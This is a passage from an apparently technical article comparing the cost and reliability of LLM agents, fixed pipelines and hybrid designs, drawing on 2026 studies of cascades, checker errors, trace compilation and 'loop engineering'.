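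With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two runs of the same system would differ by more than four points about one time in 20. Detecting a true difference of two points between systems with 80% probability would take about nine runs of each. A paired test on one run of each does not remove the need for repeated runs. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, a significant result shows that those two runs differed, but not that the systems do.

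Repeated runs cannot replace additional tasks, since ten runs of 48 tasks still give little evidence about other kinds of tasks. A sound analysis averages each system's results on each task over all runs, then compares the systems task by task.

#### Recording the full cost

The cost log should cover every model call, including calls in failed and abandoned runs and calls by any agents that the main agent starts. For each call, it should list fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately, so that anyone can recalculate the bill with a single price list. It should also record tool charges, waiting time and the time people spend on reviews and repairs.

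The tasks used to estimate costs should be a random sample. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost 1.69 times as much per attempt as those of medium difficulty. The medium tasks are the most useful for comparing accuracy, but estimating from them alone understated the cost of the whole benchmark by 20%.

Comparing many systems in full can be expensive. Testing 34 agent runs on the 48 SWE-bench tasks cost about $5,400. In simulations based on these records, Srinivasan and Menzies tried a cheaper method called successive halving, which tests every candidate on a few tasks, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. It cost about $354, and 80% of the time it chose an affordable candidate that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. The simulations assumed that each task's cost was known in advance, which is rarely true. The method is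 useful for choosing a system to buy, but measuring the effect of feedback or control still requires testing every arrangement on the same tasks.

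## How can a pipeline and an agent be combined?

Engineers can combine a pipeline and an agent in four main ways. They can fix the order of the stages and give the model some freedom inside each one, have the model write a plan that code then runs, send an agent only the tasks a pipeline fails, or turn an agent's repeated successes into code. The last design has produced the largest measured savings, cutting the cost of recurring tasks by a factor of 98 in one experiment. Each design is weakest where one part passes work to the other.

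### Fixed stages with some freedom inside them

Importers must give every product a code from the Harmonized System, an international list of about 5,000 groups of goods. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a classifier that always runs the same six stages:

1. The model extracts the product's material, form and use from the seller's description.
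2. A search program finds about forty possible four-digit headings.
3. The model reads the headings' titles and keeps about ten.
4. The model reads the legal notes for those headings, demotes any that a note rules out, and keeps three.
5. The model chooses a six-digit code under the best heading.
6. The model scores the final candidates and quotes the notes that support them.

One product was a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. After stage 3, the candidates included self-adhesive plastic film, other plastic film and other plastic articles. The rules loaded in stage 4 give priority to the most specific heading, which here is self-adhesive plastic film. The model can revise its ranking within this stage, but it cannot return to stage 2 for a new search.

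With Qwen3.6-plus, the system chose the benchmark's four-digit heading for 75.0% of 632 products and its six-digit code for 64.2%. In 54 of the 158 cases where the heading was wrong, the right one had already dropped off the list, and no later stage could restore it. In the other 104, the right heading was still on the list but the model chose another. Letting the system search again could therefore have helped with about a third of the heading errors, while the rest required better selection from the list.

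The benchmark's labels are also unreliable. With help from another model, a customs expert reviewed the 226 cases where the system and the benchmark disagreed on the six-digit code. The expert found the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34. The others were borderline or had faulty data. The expert did not review the cases where the two agreed, and some of those codes may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not run an agent on the same products or test the system without the stage 4 revisions, so the study shows that the design works reasonably well, but not that it beats the alternatives.

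*From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) describes a stricter version for translating old scientific programs. Its stages include translation, compilation, execution and testing. Compile errors, runtime errors and failed tests each have their own limit on repair attempts. A stage aborts when it reaches the limit, so the number of repairs is capped in advance, as in an ordinary check-and-retry loop.

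*NeuroPilot* (2026) compared a model's decisions with keyword rules in an otherwise identical pipeline that sorts brain scans and converts them to a standard format. The pipeline produced valid output for 94.9% of 1,600 people with the model and 86.6% with the rules. One rule discarded every scan with a certain tag, which removed an entire group of participants. Both versions returned a successful exit code for all 1,600 people, so the exit code did not reveal the lost data. A programmer who noticed the problem could correct that rule, so part of the gap reflects the quality of the rules.

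### A plan that the model writes and code runs

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that chooses the next experiment. *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) lets users describe an experiment for such a laboratory in ordinary language. A planning model turns the description into a structured workflow. Code then checks that every tool, input and loop counter in the workflow exists, and sends any errors back to the planning model. The user can inspect and edit the workflow as a block diagram before code runs it without further model calls.

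In one test task, a robot mixes three dyes to match a target colour over 12 rounds. The workflow fits on a page but makes 182 tool calls when it runs. An agent would have to generate each of those calls and reread its growing history as it goes. A round on the real equipment takes about 12 minutes, so an agent's cached history could expire between rounds.

The experiment still adapts to its results, because an optimisation algorithm uses the earlier measurements to choose each new mixture. The language model does not receive these measurements.

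Yoshikawa and Tamura tested eight models on ten tasks, each with a detailed and a short description. A workflow counted as correct if its tool calls and inputs matched a reference. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-luna and some of the six local models got every task right. When the models wrote the workflow directly as XML, only the two cloud models got every task right. Narasimhan found something similar with a typed form. Yoshikawa and Tamura did not measure how many tokens an agent would have used for the same experiments.

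The main weakness is that the code checks whether the parts of a plan exist, not whether the plan makes sense. A workflow that dispensed red dye in the amount meant for blue would pass. The user might notice the mistake in the diagram, but diagrams become harder to review as workflows grow. A fixed plan also cannot respond to an event it has no branch for, such as a blocked pipette.

### Planning first inside an agent

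An agent can also write a plan and keep control of the work. In *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent plans each repair on a graph of the faulty function. The graph shows either the order in which the function's parts can run or how values move between them. In one case, a function in Django read from a database row without checking that the row existed. The agent found that step in the graph, recorded a plan to add a condition there, and edited the code. A program then rebuilt the graph and confirmed that it contained the planned condition, and the agent stopped. The agent made 10 model calls, while the same agent without FlowPlan made 45.

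The researchers tested Claude Code with two models on 158 problems from SWE-bench Pro, 218 from SWE-bench Verified and 169 security flaws from SecBench. The table compares ordinary Claude Code with the version of FlowPlan that graphs the order of execution. The last column is calculated from the reported token counts and the relative prices that Dhruv and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark and model | Solved, ordinary | Solved, FlowPlan | Tokens, relative | Cost, relative |
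|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 46.8% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Haiku 4.5 | 61.0% | 58.7% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| SecBench, Haiku 4.5 | 29.0% | 30.8% | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 56.3% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 70.6% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| SecBench, Sonnet 5 | 37.9% | 42.0% | 0.94 | 1.08 |

None of the differences in success was significant, and each system ran only once per problem. Cost fell less than token use because most of the tokens avoided were cheap cache reads. FlowPlan probably raised the cost on SecBench, where ordinary runs were already short.

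With Haiku 4.5 on the two SWE-bench sets, FlowPlan made about three quarters of its token savings after the first edit. Without FlowPlan, the agent made about 31 more calls at that stage to reread files, inspect its changes and run tests. FlowPlan gave it a clear point at which to stop. Lin and colleagues had tested a much simpler measure, which was to instruct the agent not to run code. With Sonnet 5, that instruction saved more tokens than FlowPlan on SWE-bench Verified and SecBench.

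FlowPlan checks whether an edit matches the plan, but not whether the plan is right. In the Haiku 4.5 runs, 91% of edits matched the agent's plan, but only 39% of plans matched the developers' fix and another 21% matched it partly. Some of the other plans were valid alternatives, but many were wrong.

### A cheap pipeline first, and an agent for the failures

Suppose a pipeline costs C₁ per task, including its check, and solves a share p of the tasks. An agent costs C₂ per task. With a perfect checker, every task goes through the pipeline and the remaining 1 − p also go to the agent, so the expected cost per task is

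C₁ + (1 − p)C₂

Suppose every task goes to the pipeline first, and the agent gets only the tasks the pipeline fails. If the pipeline costs C₁ per task, the agent costs C₂, and the pipeline solves a fraction p of the tasks, this is cheaper than sending everything to the agent when p is greater than C₁/C₂. For example, if the agent costs ten times as much as the pipeline, the combination saves money when the pipeline solves more than one task in ten.

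The same formula applies to a cheap and an expensive model. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), a cheap model solved 52.5% of the harder programming tasks, which required writing whole classes, and a strong model solved 90.2%. Across all tasks, a call to the cheap model cost 4% as much as a call to the strong one. If that ratio holds for the harder tasks, trying the cheap model first would cost about half as much as using the strong model for everything (0.04 + 0.475 = 0.515). This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the tests catch every wrong program.

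#### What checker errors do to the bill

If m is the checker's missed-fault rate and r its false-alarm rate, the share of tasks that go to the agent is

e = (1 − p)(1 − m) + pr

The expected cost is C₁ + eC₂, and a share (1 − p)m of all tasks ends with an undetected wrong output from the pipeline. The table uses a pipeline that costs $1 and solves 60% of tasks, and an agent that costs $10.

| Checker | Tasks sent to the agent | Cost per task | Wrong pipeline outputs accepted |
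|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 40% | $5.00 | 0% |
| Accepts 30% of wrong outputs | 28% | $3.80 | 12% |
| Rejects 30% of correct outputs | 58% | $6.80 | 0% |
| Does both | 46% | $5.60 | 12% |

When the checker misses a fault, the system looks cheaper because it doesn't call the agent. A checker that accepts almost everything produces low costs but many wrong answers, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) measured this effect. The error rate visible to operators, which came from the same checker that had missed the errors, stayed at about 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers rose as high as 32%. An engineer therefore needs to test a random sample of accepted outputs with a separate, stronger check.

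False alarms can remove much of the saving. *ARIA* (2026) tests car entertainment systems, and a stronger model rechecks every scenario in which the first model reports a bug. In the single-agent version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported bugs in 23 of 30 scenarios, 18 of them wrongly, so the stronger model had to repeat most of the work. It cleared eight scenarios, two ended in errors, and 13 still counted as bugs. Since only five of the original reports were right, at least eight false alarms remained.

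The formula also treats C₂ as the same for every task, but the tasks that reach the agent are usually harder than average, so an engineer should measure the agent's cost and success rate on those tasks. If they resemble the hardest warehouse problem in the scheduling study by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, on which every arrangement failed, the engineer pays for both the pipeline and the agent and gets no result.

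With three or more stages, judging each stage on its own can mislead. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example with stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 per task. Removing the first stage would raise the average cost from 12.8 to 22, even though that stage accepts only 10% of tasks and the next one costs just 2. The second stage's checker would wrongly reject the tasks that the first stage accepts and send them to the most expensive stage.

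### Turning an agent's successful runs into code

An agent usually works out a recurring task from scratch each time. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a Microsoft system that gradually replaces such work with code. The system deals with faults in the company's cloud network and has three types of procedure.

| Type | What the model does | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | Investigates freely within limits, with human approval for changes | 10,000–50,000 |
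| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies information at certain steps of a fixed procedure | 1,000–5,000 |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 0 |

A new kind of fault goes to an agent. If the agent resolves it, software turns the successful steps into a procedure, replacing details such as device names with variables. By default, the procedure becomes hybrid after at least ten successful runs, provided that at least 90% of runs follow the same sequence of actions, there are no safety violations, and the procedure passes tests generated from earlier runs. It becomes fully deterministic after at least 50 successful hybrid runs, provided that the model's classifications are 99% consistent and a person has reviewed the code.

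Over eight months, the deterministic share of runs rose from zero to about 45%, while another 30% became hybrid and 25% still used agents. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending fell by about 40% or more. The change in the mix could explain the whole drop in cost per incident. If an agent run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run uses 3,000, the middle of Malik's ranges, average token use would fall by 72%. However, the figures come from one company and there was no control group, so cheaper models or easier incidents may also have contributed.

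*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. One task might be to move a wake-up alarm half an hour later and switch off the others. A compiler agent studied successful runs and wrote a workflow with three kinds of step: ordinary operations, choices from a fixed list, and open-ended text. Only the choices and the open-ended text can require a model.

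The workflows solved every new instance of three families of tasks, at 1/98 of the original agent's cost and 76 times its speed. Compiling each workflow took three to five minutes and paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs, so it must have cost about as much as running the agent that many times. That isn't worthwhile for a task that comes up a few times a year. The new instances were variations on familiar requests, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the approach would handle new kinds of task.

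Other results are less conclusive. In *TraceCompiler* (2026), a compiled payment workflow passed 15 of 21 tests on unseen examples, but the researchers had to translate it into working calls by hand. *WorkflowGen* (Wei, Wang and Shi, 2026) proposes reusing an old procedure when a new request is similar enough. It gives a preliminary estimate of a 40% reduction in token use, but no quantitative experiment supports that figure.

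#### When a procedure stops working

Malik's system moves a procedure back to a more flexible type if it fails, violates a safety rule or no longer passes its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the code could no longer read it. The system returned the procedure to the hybrid type so that a model could interpret the new format. After a series of clean runs, the procedure became deterministic again.

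This works when the failure is visible. If an update changed the units of a number but not its format, as in the *DUCTILE* study of jet engine parts, the code might keep running with wrong values. The generated tests would catch this only if they covered the change. The first promotion threshold is also low. Ten successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since even fifty are compatible with a true success rate of 94%.

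A system may fail repeatedly if it cannot switch back to the agent. *Good to Go* (2026) describes software that records one successful run and replays it without a model. If the software cannot create a recording, it continues to use the model. But if a step fails during a replay, it logs the error and tries the replay again at the next scheduled time. Retrying would not help if the file format had changed permanently.

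One recorded run also shows little about which details can vary. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a study of the FlashScript system, in which programs written from a single run did markedly worse on new cases than programs written from a general template of the request.

### Dependency graphs for work that changes often

Engineering results often depend on one another. A simulation goes out of date when its mesh changes, but not when someone adds a paragraph to the report's introduction. A dependency graph records which results each step uses, so code can rerun only the steps a change affects, as software build tools have long done.

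Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, applied the idea to model output. The system gives each result an identifier,

k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u})

where σ_v is the definition of step v, x_v is its input, the k_u are the identifiers of the results it depends on, and h is a function that turns all of these into a short code. If k_v is unchanged, the system reuses the stored result. If it has changed, the system runs the step again, together with everything that depends on it.

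They tested this with GPT-5.2 on a policy memo about expanding telehealth, running each condition three times. In the first task, the update concerned staff recruitment and should not have affected the memo. The graph system left the memo unchanged in every run and used 382 input tokens. Two ordinary update prompts, one of which stated exactly what had changed, used about 11,700 input tokens and rewrote the memo every time. Five of the six new versions included irrelevant material about recruitment.

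In the second task, the researchers added a budget limit to the criteria behind the memo. Every system included the limit in the final memo, but only the graph system kept the supporting documents fully consistent with it. The graph system took 74 seconds, compared with 31 and 39 for the ordinary prompts, because it updated the documents one after another.

The comparison gave the graph system a large advantage, because it received the list of dependencies and the ordinary prompts did not. Each ordinary update was a single model call, so the study did not test an agent that could inspect the documents and decide which to change. The study did not use engineering tasks. Both authors work for a company, ThruWire. The method also relies on a correct graph, because the system will keep using an outdated result if a dependency is missing.

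### The debate over "loop engineering"

In June 2026, several well-known developers said that instead of prompting coding agents themselves, they now designed loops to do it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview, "My job is to write loops." Addy Osmani named the practice loop engineering in a blog post that month. Sceptics called it "a renamed cron job", referring to the standard tool for running programs on a schedule.

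*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this discussion and found broad agreement that such a system should have a trigger, a stopping condition that a machine can check, saved notes on its progress, an independent checker, a spending limit and clear points at which to ask a person. Much of this agreement goes back to the same few posts, and none of the sources tested the advice systematically.

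The best-known claims of success are also self-reported. They include about 1,300 agent-written code changes a week at the payments company Stripe and 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. Reported failures include a loop for repairing automated builds that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours.

Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source projects and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217, or 0.6%. In 180 of those projects, project events started the agent, mostly to review proposed changes. The true share is probably higher, because the search could not find loops that developers ran only on their own computers. The researchers have planned but not yet run an experiment on how goals and automatic code checks affect the results.

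The most useful advice from the debate is that a loop is justified only if the result of one turn changes the next action. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) takes this rule from community discussions. An agent that edits code in response to a failed test would qualify, but one that writes the same kind of report every night without using the previous one is just a scheduled task. Many of the automatic reviews that Lulla and colleagues counted might not qualify as loops under this rule.

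Macedo also classified 50 published loops by hand. In 70% of them, the main check was a test or a fixed rule, while 22% relied mainly on a model's judgement. People started 78% of the loops themselves. These figures cover one public catalogue, classified by one person, and Macedo did not measure whether any of the loops worked better than a single prompt.

Applied strictly, the rule would exclude blind resampling, even though for small models this often worked at least as well as showing them their errors. The rule is therefore useful for deciding whether a system needs to carry feedback from one turn to the next, but a poor guide to whether trying again is worthwhile.
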